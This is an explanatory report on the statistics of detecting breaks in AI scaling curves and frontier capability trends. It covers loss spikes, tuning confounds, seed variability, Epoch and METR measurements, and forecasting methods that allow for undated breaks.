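Even with a constant learning rate, the errors can start to behave differently partway through a run. In the valley model, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηa. If the curvature a exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the bottom and lands further up the other side. With a = 20, the swings die out at a learning rate of 0.09, where the factor is −0.8, but grow at 0.11, where it is −1.2.

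Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that ordinary networks approach this limit on their own. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from all the training examples and so has no batch noise. The largest curvature of the loss surface tended to rise until it reached 2/η, then stayed at or just above that value. (The literature calls this curvature "sharpness", which has nothing to do with the sharpness of a break.)

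In one experiment, a small network learned to classify 5,000 images with a learning rate of 0.01, so the curvature limit was 200. The loss fell smoothly until the curvature crossed that limit. Swings in the steepest direction then grew for about 215 steps before the loss spiked, though at first they were too small to affect it. After the spike, the loss rose and fell over short periods but kept falling over long ones. In a similar run, the curvature started to rise again as soon as the learning rate was cut.

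A test that estimated the size of the errors from the smooth stretch would probably signal a break at the first spike, even though the long-run decline continued. Curvature could serve as a precursor because its limit is known before training starts, but it would predict a change in the short-term behaviour of the loss, not a lasting change of slope.

The result does not transfer directly to language models, because developers train them on random batches. Cohen and colleagues report that the curvature does not settle at any fixed value with random batches. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) describes a stochastic version of the edge, where reducing the batch size can make training unstable in the local valley model.

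The limit on curvature also depends on the training algorithm. Adam, which most language-model developers use in some form, adjusts the step size for each parameter and averages recent gradients. According to *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026), Adam's limit applies to a rescaled curvature and is higher by a factor of (1 + β1)/(1 − β1), where β1 controls the averaging. At the common setting of 0.9, that factor is 19. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), whether the curvature rises depends on its starting value and on the effective learning rate.

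### Spikes, restarts and changes of data

The same kind of instability can explain some loss spikes. Adam divides each step by a running average of past gradient sizes. If the gradients stay small, the average shrinks and the effective steps grow until they are too large for the local curvature. In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025), a transformer with about 10 million parameters had seven spikes, each coinciding with a sustained period when the curvature along the gradient exceeded the stability limit. Giving recent gradients more weight in the running average reduced the number of spikes, including in a 187-million-parameter language model.

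Changing the batch size can have a similar effect. *COPUS* (2026) finds spikes when the batch size and the learning rate increase together during training. For a few steps after the increase, Adam's average still reflects the old gradients, so its updates are too large.

Loss spikes can still appear after a long calm stretch of training. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) describes slow "time-bomb" spikes that appear only after prolonged training. The timing of spikes also differs between similar runs. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an earlier language model, places the vast majority of spikes in the first 40% of training. *K2-Horizon* reports only 52% in that period for its most comparable model, and finds that the size of the gradient gives little warning. An analyst who calibrated a test on the late part of the K2-V2 run would therefore expect too few spikes in the K2-Horizon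 run.

Developers then intervene, which changes the series again. *K2-V2* describes rolling the model back after wide spikes and reconstructing a clean run by joining the checkpoints that led to the final model. The resulting curve omits the failed branches, so its errors appear to vary less than those of the full training process. The procedure in *Every FLOP Counts* skips the affected update, returns its data to later batches and, if the spike persists, lowers the learning rate for that step. Both are sensible ways to protect a model, but the resulting observations no longer come from one uninterrupted process.

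A change in the training data can shift the loss without any change in the network. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 on ordinary text and 1.5 on code. If the share of code rises from 20% to 40%, the average training loss falls at once from 2.7 to 2.4. Measuring the loss on a fixed set of held-out text removes this jump, but the slope can still change afterwards because the new mixture may teach the network more or less about that text.

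The effects of data and learning rate can also interact. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) fits an annealing term like that of Tissue and colleagues to models trained on text and captioned images, and finds that the benefit of annealing depends on the data mixture. If a developer changes the mixture and lowers the learning rate at the same time, subtracting a correction estimated on the old mixture will not remove all of the bend.

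### When every point is a separately tuned model

Using only finished models removes most of the dependence between successive steps, but the points may no longer be comparable. Each model has its own batch size, learning rate, warm-up and training length, and a setting that suits a large model may be poor for a small one. If poor settings do less harm as models get larger, they bend the scaling curve.

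Suppose that the best possible loss falls by 10% with each tenfold increase in compute, from 4.00 to 3.60, 3.24 and 2.92. Poor settings add 0.50 to the smallest model's loss, 0.20 to the next, 0.05 to the third and nothing to the largest. The measured losses are then 4.50, 3.80, 3.29 and 2.92, which fall by 16%, 13% and 11%. Progress seems to be slowing, although the best possible loss follows a straight line on log-log axes.

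Something like this happened in the study by Kaplan and colleagues. They estimated an exponent of 0.73 for the best model size, compared with about 0.50 in Hoffmann's study, and this higher estimate contributed to the break that Kaplan and colleagues predicted. Hoffmann and colleagues suggested that the earlier study erred by not matching the learning-rate schedule to each training length. They showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the exponent.

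Porian and colleagues tested this in more than 900 training runs, with 16 model sizes from 5 to 901 million parameters. They reproduced Kaplan's setup on two datasets and then corrected one feature at a time.

| Setup | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Also count the last layer's compute | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
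| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the settings for each size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The right comparison for the first row is 0.88, Kaplan's exponent before an adjustment for batch size reduced it to 0.73. The last layer turns the network's internal numbers into predictions, and leaving it out of the model's size underestimated the largest models by about 10% and the smallest by about 90%. The warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, so small models had to train longer than was efficient to get past it. This made the best amount of data grow too slowly with compute and the best model size grow too fast.

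Matching the decay to each run moved the exponent only from about 0.60 to 0.57. The last row uses no decay, yet its exponents are close to Hoffmann's. This is strong evidence against decay as the main cause. Porian and colleagues acknowledge that "schedule" could also include the warm-up, in which case Hoffmann's explanation was partly right. The result concerns how to divide compute between model size and data. It is no reason to abandon decay, since a constant learning rate still gives a higher loss.

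*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) independently traces much of the gap to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters at small scales. Pearce and Song simulated Hoffmann's study under those conditions and got exponents close to Kaplan's. Both investigations found that the compute or parameter count was a major cause, but Pearce and Song did not identify the problem with the warm-up.

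For break detection, the effect on the loss matters more than the effect on the exponent. Porian and colleagues found that a shorter warm-up and better tuning each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at small compute budgets but made little difference at larger ones. The benefit of learning-rate decay instead grew with compute. A power law with a floor extrapolated well only for the tuned runs. An unexpected bend in a comparison of models is therefore a reason to check whether the smallest models were well tuned before looking for a change in how networks scale.

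### Seeds that split into two groups

Even perfectly tuned models can have errors whose distribution changes with scale. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds at each model size. The smallest models all failed. At many larger sizes, some runs solved most of the 40-digit sums, others failed most of them, and few fell in between. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose fairly gradually, while the most common score jumped.

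The average of such runs doesn't describe any of them. If half the runs score 90% and half score zero, the average is 45%, which no run scored. The variance between runs also depends on the share of successes, q. If successful runs score h and failed runs score l, the variance is q·(1 − q)·(h − l)², plus any variation within each group. The next table assumes scores of 90% and zero and ignores variation within groups.

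| Share of successful runs | Average score | Standard deviation, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 20 |
| 20% | 18% | 36 |
| 50% | 45% | 45 |
| 80% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 85.5% | 20 |

So the noise is greatest in the middle of the jump, where a test needs precision. An analyst who measured the noise at a size where every run fails would badly underestimate it.

Most scaling studies train one model per size, so the position of the jump depends partly on luck. Suppose the chance of success at five successive sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A series with one run per size has a 57% chance of showing a single clean jump, which could come at any of four places. It has a 41% chance of including a success followed by a failure at a larger size. In the remaining 2% of cases, all five runs succeed or all five fail. None of these series would show that the underlying probability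 rose by the same amount each time.

Zhao and colleagues also looked for two groups of runs with a language model of 500 million parameters. Training it from scratch 80 times would have been too expensive, so they reset its final attention layer and output layer with different seeds and continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, one group scored near zero because it did not produce answers in the right format, and the other scored at least 25%, which is chance level. With more than 20% MMLU data, all 80 runs scored around or above chance, as did a model three times as large with only 10%. These runs share most of their starting parameters, so they may not show how much fully independent runs would differ.

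The two groups also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers, so all-or-nothing scoring alone did not cause the split. But the loss on the general training text had a single smooth peak. This violation therefore seems to affect curves of particular abilities much more than ordinary loss curves.

In the addition task, successful runs appeared abruptly when the network reached three layers or two attention heads, although most runs at that size still failed. Someone who trained many seeds at that size could see the rare successes and forecast that they would become common in larger models. If 5% of runs succeed, a single seed will most likely fail, but 20 seeds have a 64% chance of including at least one success, and 80 seeds have a 98% chance.

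### What the remedies leave uncorrected

Testing the residuals from a formula that accounts for the learning-rate schedule, such as Tissue's or Luo's, removes most of the bend caused by annealing. The analyst should estimate the formula's constants on other runs, because a formula fitted to the run under test can absorb part of a real break. Even then, the remaining errors are correlated across steps. A prediction that is 0.2% too low at one step will probably be too low at the next thousand, so a sensitive test may detect the formula's errors rather than a break. The correction also has to suit the model's size, because Tissue and colleagues and *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* both find that annealing has a larger effect on text loss in larger models. The correction does not address changing variance or spikes.

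Block resampling accounts for dependence between residuals. The analyst cuts the residuals into blocks, draws blocks at random to build many artificial series without a break, and computes the test statistic in each. Each block has to be long enough to preserve the correlation. If neighbouring residuals have a correlation of 0.99, those 300 steps apart still have a correlation of about 0.05, so blocks of 1,000 steps would be reasonable. A series of 10,000 steps then contains only ten separate blocks, which is very few for estimating a rare extreme. The method also mixes early and late residuals, so it gives the wrong critical value if the variance has changed. Dividing each residual by the recent scatter helps when the variance changes slowly, but not when it changes at the same time as the suspected break.

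Neither of these methods can show what another run would have done, which requires repeated seeds. Several runs at each size give a direct estimate of the noise and can reveal two separate groups of runs. Two or three seeds are enough to expose a large spread, but not to estimate the share of runs that succeed. Reporting every run, or at least the share that succeed and their average score, is more informative than reporting a single average. However, repetition cannot remove an error that all the seeds share. For example, if Kaplan and colleagues had trained every model a hundred times with the same warm-up, their estimate of the exponent would have been more precise but still wrong.

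The remedy for shared errors is a consistent recipe, meaning a fixed rule for changing the settings with model size. Identical settings aren't enough. Kaplan used the same warm-up for every model, which hurt the small ones most. Porian and colleagues set the number of warm-up tokens equal to the number of parameters, and derived the batch size and learning rate from power laws fitted to models with 5 to 108 million parameters. At 901 million parameters, this rule gave a loss of 2.943, in line with the trend from smaller budgets.

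The rule for choosing training settings at larger scales is itself an extrapolation. If it stops working at some scale, the loss will rise above the trend, just as it would if the network's response to scale had changed. Retuning the largest model distinguishes the two causes, because a bend caused by poor settings should disappear. But this requires several more runs at the most expensive size, and developers of frontier models also change their methods from one model to the next, so there may be no fixed recipe to check.

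## What have break tests shown about the trend in frontier AI capability?

Researchers test whether AI progress has changed pace by looking for breaks in frontier curves, which track the capability of the best available model by date. Their results fairly consistently show that progress sped up in 2024. It is much harder to tell whether the pace changed again in 2026, partly because the newest models can do most of the tasks used to measure them.

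### Two measures of the best available model

No single benchmark (a standard set of test questions) covers a long enough period. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the top models score too close to the maximum to tell apart.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

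score = σ(α_b·(C_m − D_b))

where σ is the standard S-curve from 0 to 1, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A program chooses these numbers to fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On an invented benchmark with D = 2 and α = 3, the formula predicts scores of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5. Models that took both an old and a new benchmark link the two, which allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. The public ECI uses larger units, called points.

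METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes in 50% of attempts. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs the AI system on each task several times, fits a curve relating success to human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, not the AI system's own working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity.

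If the horizon doubles at regular intervals, its logarithm rises in a straight line. A break is a lasting change in the doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Ho and colleagues found that their index rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the horizon, so a break in one series should also appear in the other.

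### What a series of records leaves out

Both trends follow the models that scored higher than every earlier one, and these record scores depend partly on how many models are tested. Suppose five models have the same true capability, and each measurement has an error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the five scores will be about 2.3 points too high on average. With 20 such models, the highest score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. A year with more releases can therefore raise the record slightly even if the models are no better.

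METR's series also contained few records, with 15 between February 2019 and November 2025 and only three of those before 2023. METR warns that its list of the most capable models is incomplete because it lacks the capacity to test every release. If METR skips a record-holder, the rise appears in the series only when it tests the next one.

Finally, developers change how they build the models. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI reports that the ECI frontier has since advanced by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Progress at the frontier can speed up without a break in either group's trend, because the faster-improving reasoning models overtake the non-reasoning ones.

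### The change of pace in 2024

Ho and colleagues fitted a piecewise line with one breakpoint to the frontier models' scores on their index. They estimated the breakpoint's date from the data and got April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and by 0.689 afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. Under their formula for converting the index into time horizons, these slopes correspond to doubling times of about 6.4 and 3.3 months.

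| Analysis | Series | Date of change | Change of pace | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Their index | April 2024 | 0.352 to 0.689 units a year | 1.95 |
| Epoch AI | ECI | April 2024 | About 8 to about 15 points a year | 1.9 |
| Epoch AI | Time horizon | October 2024 | 40% faster | 1.4 |
| METR's estimates, as compared by Ho and colleagues | Time horizon | 2024 | Doubling time of 7 months to 4 months | 1.75 |

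The estimates all indicate that progress accelerated, but they differ on when and by how much. They are also not fully independent, because both series cover many of the same models.

The April date is also five months before the first reasoning models, which Epoch AI links to the acceleration. The shape of the fitted line may explain the gap. If its two segments have to meet, a sudden jump followed by faster progress moves the breakpoint earlier, to where the new line crosses the old one. With the slopes Ho and colleagues found, a jump of 0.14 units in September 2024 would put the breakpoint in April.

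Epoch AI's later *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did find acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. It compared eight curves by fitting each to the earliest models, measuring its prediction errors over the next six months, then adding one more model and repeating the process. The best description was one line for non-reasoning models and another for reasoning models, with a one-off jump between them and progress two to three times as fast afterwards.

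However, several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well on each series. The data therefore support an acceleration but don't show that it was abrupt, and a gradual acceleration would have no single date.

A single straight line fitted the fourth series, which is based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems. The series covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a test would have had little power to find a break. Models also get just five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained them for. Epoch AI adds that the three accelerating series mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

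These findings are all retrospective. In March 2025, METR's paper raised the possibility of faster growth, but according to *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's later update, that suggestion was based on only six data points. Ho and colleagues published their breakpoint about 20 months after the date it marks. They also extended the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024 and found that it would have slightly underestimated the next year's models.

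### What is an alarm worth?

Ho and colleagues also asked how quickly their method would detect a future acceleration. They simulated models whose capability rises steadily until 2027 and then faster, generated benchmark scores for them, and fitted the index and the piecewise line to those scores. The method detects an acceleration if the ratio of the slope after the breakpoint to the slope before it is above a threshold. They used a threshold of 2 for the historical data, and the ratio they found there, 1.95, was just below it.

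With moderate noise and every new model on the faster trend, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. Noise affected detection time most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. The size of the acceleration made little difference.

This detection speed may be optimistic. The example simulates 600 models over ten years, each tested on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, whereas real developers and evaluators choose which results to publish. The printed equation also adds noise only to models before the acceleration. That may be a misprint, but if the simulation worked the same way, detection in real data would take longer.

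The method also raised false alarms in an average of 38% of simulated series without an acceleration, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the pace has doubled in the period under test, and that the method detects 90% of real doublings. In 1,000 such periods, 200 would contain a doubling, and the method would detect 180 of them. At the average false-alarm rate, the other 800 would produce 304 false alarms. Only 180 of the 484 alarms, or 37%, would be correct.

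| False alarm rate | Chance of a doubling after an alarm | Chance of a doubling without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 62% | 3% |
| 38% | 37% | 4% |
| 54% | 29% | 5% |

An alarm would raise the probability of a doubling from 20% to about 40%, while no alarm would lower it to about 4%. The method would be more useful for ruling out a doubling than for establishing one if its power really is 90%. That power is doubtful with a threshold of 2, because noise would push an unbiased estimate below 2 about half the time if the pace had exactly doubled.

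The threshold also discards information. Under this rule, the 2024 ratio of 1.95 counts as no detection and would lower the probability of a doubling to 4%, whereas a ratio of 2.01 would raise it to 37%. A difference of 0.06 can't justify such different conclusions. The case for an acceleration in 2024 is stronger than the rule suggests because it no longer depends on a few months of data. The faster pace has lasted for two years, and it also appears in METR's separate set of tasks.

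Ho and colleagues call their detection method "fairly *ad hoc*" and recommend using it to flag periods for further investigation. In *Jolting Technologies*, Orban (2025) reports false alarm rates of 5% to 15% for a different detector, which looks for increasing acceleration. He tested it only on simulated series, not on real capability data.

### An S-curve fitted to the time horizon

A series that looks exponential could also be the early part of an S-curve, in which growth slows and then stops. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted such a curve to METR's 15 record-holders:

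h = γ·σ(δ1·d + δ2)

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. At the turning point, where the curve stops getting steeper, σ equals one half, so the ceiling is twice the horizon at that date. The fitted turning point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out.

We can estimate the ceiling from the models released on either side of that date. tdko, a forum user, gives METR's figure for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, as 90 minutes. METR put GPT-5, released that August, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. A straight line between the two figures reaches 111 minutes on 6 June, which implies a ceiling of about 3.7 hours.

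Later measurements are well above that. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the same month the S-curve paper appeared. The previous leader, GPT-5.2, had about half that horizon.

METR revised its tasks in January 2026, so these figures are not directly comparable with the older ones. Lee gives GPT-5's horizon after the revision as about 3 hours, roughly 30% higher than before. Even if the revision raised every horizon by half, the ceiling would be only about 5.5 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5 hours, so that one measurement doesn't rule out the curve. But the central estimate for Opus 4.6 is more than twice the adjusted ceiling, and later models have even longer horizons.

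The S-curve fit the original data closely, with a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. These correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair. They chose their curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. A 10% error is 14 minutes for GPT-5 but less than half a minute for GPT-4, so a close fit in minutes depends mainly on matching the last few models. The S-curve also has three adjustable constants, while the exponential has two.

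Their paper includes a more elaborate model that multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic abilities of language models and one for reasoning. In this model, basic abilities passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would reach its own on 6 June 2026. The model's projection stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levels off, so only the most recent measurements can test it.

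Ge and colleagues wanted to show that forecasts of continued exponential growth are fragile. They state that they did not intend to make a rigorous forecast, and they accept that such growth is plausible. The failure of the simple curve doesn't refute their argument, because a slowdown could still come later.

METR's general reason for not fitting S-curves is that it has seen no sign of growth slowing. When the data cover only the early part of the curve, small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. For example, if the ceiling is 20 times the horizon that an exponential trend has reached, the S-curve is only about 5% below the exponential, and METR's measurements are far too imprecise to detect that gap. For the same reason, a good exponential fit doesn't show that no ceiling is near.

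### Has the pace changed again in 2026?

In September 2026, Epoch AI described the frontier on the ECI as having advanced linearly since September 2024, which gives no indication of another break. But a recent change would be hard to see because individual scores are uncertain. Epoch AI scores Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, at 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval is almost 7 points wide, or about six months of progress at the current pace. If the pace doubled, the frontier would be only 3.5 points above the old trend three months later.

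The set of benchmarks in the index also changes. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that the index now includes seven more. New benchmarks keep the index from saturating, but they can also change the estimated gaps between models.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter rule to a single company, requiring progress at five times the earlier trend over at least three months. It compared Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, with Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos Preview scored 161 and Opus 4.5 scored 145, a pace of 43.6 points a year. The baseline from two earlier Claude models was 16.4 points a year, so progress was 2.66 times the earlier trend, well below the threshold.

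The same ratio would have exceeded the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues used. Neither result is reliable, because each slope comes from only two models. An error of 3 points in the difference between Mythos and Opus 4.5 would change the ratio by 0.5. Testing a model because its scores look striking also raises the chance of a false alarm, as does testing a break date chosen by eye.

METR's series has a more serious measurement problem. Its doubling time depends on the starting date. Using METR's results file, Poleg gives about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023. *METR Time Horizons* gives about 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025. Either a sudden or a gradual acceleration would produce this pattern.

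To estimate a horizon, METR needs both tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. In January 2026 it increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Opus 4.6 still solved some of the hardest tasks, so the results put little upper limit on its estimated horizon. Lee notes that the interval for this estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours and concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

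That interval covers a thirteenfold range, or 3.7 doublings. At one doubling every four months, this is about 15 months of progress. Suppose a break at the start of 2026 had cut the doubling time from four months to two. The horizon would then be twice as long as on the old trend after four months and four times as long after eight. A single measurement this imprecise would have 80% power only nine or ten months after the break, even for an analyst who knew the old trend exactly. (This treats the range as a 95% interval with symmetrical errors on a logarithmic scale.)

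Testing more models would help less than usual, because the horizons of the strongest models all depend on the same few long tasks. If those tasks are easier for AI systems than expected from the time humans need for them, every new model's horizon will be overestimated and the trend will seem to accelerate. METR has warned since May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Such a measurement could fit the old trend, a faster one or a somewhat slower one.

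METR released an update with much longer tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes them as continued exponential growth in some capabilities. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites The Information in reporting that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, have a time horizon of about a work week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

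If these second-hand figures are right, a 40-hour horizon is about seven times the adjusted ceiling of the simple S-curve, and the doubling time is almost the same as the 3.5 months estimated in January. The similar doubling time is not evidence of a new break, but a doubling time fitted over a long period would barely change if the pace had shifted only in the last few months. The longer tasks let METR measure longer horizons, but a comparison with earlier models is sound only if their horizons were measured on the same tasks.

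A change could also affect only some kinds of work. Newsroom America reports that in METR's update, staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It also mentions a heavily redacted METR study suggesting that AI might have doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Globaia's summary of that study notes that METR's figure includes unreleased models, so any such acceleration might not yet appear in the public series.

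Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmark trends greatly overstate progress on real work. He finds that the length of tasks OpenAI's systems could complete inside the company at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months of data from one company can't establish a break, and the slower growth may only reflect how messy real research tasks are. But if the difference persists, a test could find a change in METR's series with no matching change in how models perform on the work developers actually give them.

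## How can a forecast allow for a break it cannot date?

A developer budgeting for a larger model needs a forecast of its loss even if nobody can tell whether the curve will break before that scale. The forecast can allow for a break by giving it a probability and a range of possible sizes. This is less useful than knowing the scale at which the curve will break, but it keeps the developer from assuming the latest slope is certain to continue.

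### Six conditions for forecasting a break

*Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks* (Castle, Fawcett and Hendry, 2011) lists six necessary conditions for forecasting a break in an economic series. The table applies them to scaling curves.

| Condition | On a scaling curve |
|---|---|
| The break is predictable | Running out of new text has a cause that exists in advance. A random escape from a valley in the loss surface has no predictable date. |
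| Relevant information exists | The amount of unique text is relevant, and so is a precursor inside the network. |
| The forecaster has it in time | A developer can count the text before training, but a precursor appears only during the run. |
| The forecasting model uses it | A curve of loss against compute ignores the text supply. A formula with a term for repeated text includes it. |
| There is a workable way to choose the model | Held-back points can help choose the number of breaks already in the data, but not the number still to come. |
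| The forecast is accurate enough, with a reliable margin of error | Kaplan and colleagues' crossing point could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. |

Castle and colleagues illustrate the conditions with the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004. The earthquake that caused it had physical causes, but nobody had the measurements needed to predict it. Once the wave was moving, instruments like those already in the Pacific could have warned people on the coasts in its path. Castle and colleagues admit they have no clear example of anyone forecasting an economic break before it occurred.

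They also separate the regular forces that move a series from the "break drivers" that change how it responds to those forces. The demand for money, for example, depends on incomes, prices and interest rates. A 1984 British law let banks pay interest on current accounts, which changed how much money people held at the same incomes and prices. For a scaling curve, the regular forces are model size, data and compute, and a driver might be the supply of text or a new training method. By training more models below the break, we can measure the effect of the regular forces more precisely, but we may learn nothing about the drivers.

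### Learning from past breaks

A forecaster who doesn't know the drivers can still use the history of breaks. In *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004) divide a series into regimes separated by breaks. They treat each regime's coefficients and noise level as random draws from common distributions, and estimate the centre and spread of those distributions from the regimes so far. The model therefore predicts that the next slope will be similar to past slopes if those were close together, and predicts a wide range if they varied widely.

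The length of a regime is also random. In each period, the regime continues with probability p, so it lasts at least h more periods with probability p^h. If p is 0.985 per month, a regime has an 83% chance of lasting another year and a 40% chance of lasting another five. The forecast is a weighted average of the outcomes under the current regime and under newly drawn coefficients, with more weight on the new coefficients the further ahead it looks. The method also averages over the number of past breaks, since that number is uncertain.

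Pesaran and colleagues tested the method on monthly interest rates for US Treasury bills. They fitted it to data from 1947 to 1997, in which they found six breaks, and forecast the next 60 months. The typical error was 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.06 for a model fitted to the whole record without allowing for breaks and 2.00 for one fitted to the latest five years.

Rates fell sharply after 2000, probably because of another break. In 2001 and 2002, about two-thirds of the actual rates were in the outer 10% of the range predicted by a version that assumed no new break, compared with none for the version that allowed for one. However, all 60 forecasts start from the same month and cover the same probable break, so this is closer to one success than to 60.

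### How likely is a break in the next tenfold increase?

A simpler calculation works for a scaling curve with only a few breaks. Suppose that a curve had three breaks over six tenfold increases in compute, and that breaks occur independently at a constant rate of λ per tenfold increase. The forecaster does not know λ and starts from the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that adds little information and here weights each λ in proportion to λ^(−1/2).

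After k breaks in T tenfold increases, the weight on each λ becomes proportional to λ^(k−1/2)·e^(−λT). For a given λ, the chance of no break in the next tenfold increase is e^(−λ). Averaging this over the possible values of λ gives

P(at least one break) = 1 − (T/(T + 1))^(k + 1/2)

With k = 3 and T = 6, this is 1 − (6/7)^3.5, or 42%. The data leave the rate λ very uncertain. Its 95% range is 0.14 to 1.33, which gives a chance between 13% and 74%.

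A break that could either slow or speed up progress widens the range of a forecast more than it shifts the centre. Suppose the current exponent is 0.3, and a break would come halfway through the next tenfold increase (on the logarithmic axis) and change the exponent to 0.1 or 0.5 with equal probability. Without a break, the loss above the floor falls to 50% of its present value. It falls to 63% if progress slows and 40% if it speeds up. The weighted average is 51%, almost the same as the forecast without a break, but the loss now has a 42% chance of being well above or below that average.

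The constant rate is hard to defend because it depends on the choice of axis. If breaks came at a constant rate per unit of compute, the next tenfold increase would cover nine times as much compute as the whole record, and the formula would give 99.97% instead of 42%. A logarithmic axis is conventional for scaling curves, but that doesn't mean breaks are evenly spread along it.

The calculation also ignores when the past breaks occurred. If all three came in the first two tenfold increases, a forecaster who used only the four since then would estimate an 11% chance of a break. If they came in the last two instead, using only those two would give 76%. These figures exaggerate how much timing matters, because the forecaster chose each period after seeing where the breaks fell. But breaks with specific causes are unlikely to occur at a steady rate, and an average from years when text was plentiful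 is a poor guide for a developer who is about to run out of it.

The count of three is doubtful too. A floor in the loss or a change in the learning rate can look like a break. Dismissing one of the three as an artefact would lower the estimate to 32%, and finding a fourth would raise it to 50%. Tests can also miss large changes. Casini and Perron describe simulations with correlated neighbouring errors in which a common test for a shift in the mean became less likely to detect the shift as it grew.

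### A network trained on simulated curves

Few scaling curves have enough breaks to estimate such distributions. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* uses simulated curves instead. A program generates some curves that fall without a break, some that fall with one to three breaks, and some that fall, rise and fall again. It builds the falling segments from two older scaling formulas and adds noise. A transformer then learns to predict the rest of each curve from the part before a cutoff.

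After training on 1.6 million simulated curves, the network takes the first part of a real curve and returns a probability distribution for each later point. In effect, the simulated curves are its prior, and it gives more weight to those that resemble the real curve so far. Unlike a BNSL fit, it doesn't require the user to choose the number of breaks.

The team tested the network on four collections of real curves. The table gives the average error in natural-log units, so an error of 0.03 is about 3%. LC-PFN is the earlier network of the same type, designed for training curves.

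| Curves | New network | BNSL | Best older formula | LC-PFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 from image classification | 0.028 | 0.041 | 0.042 | 0.043 |
| 44 from language tasks and small language models | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 192 from large language models | 0.027 | 0.100 | 0.041 | 0.029 |
| 16 with double descent | 0.034 | 0.047 | 0.091 | 0.071 |

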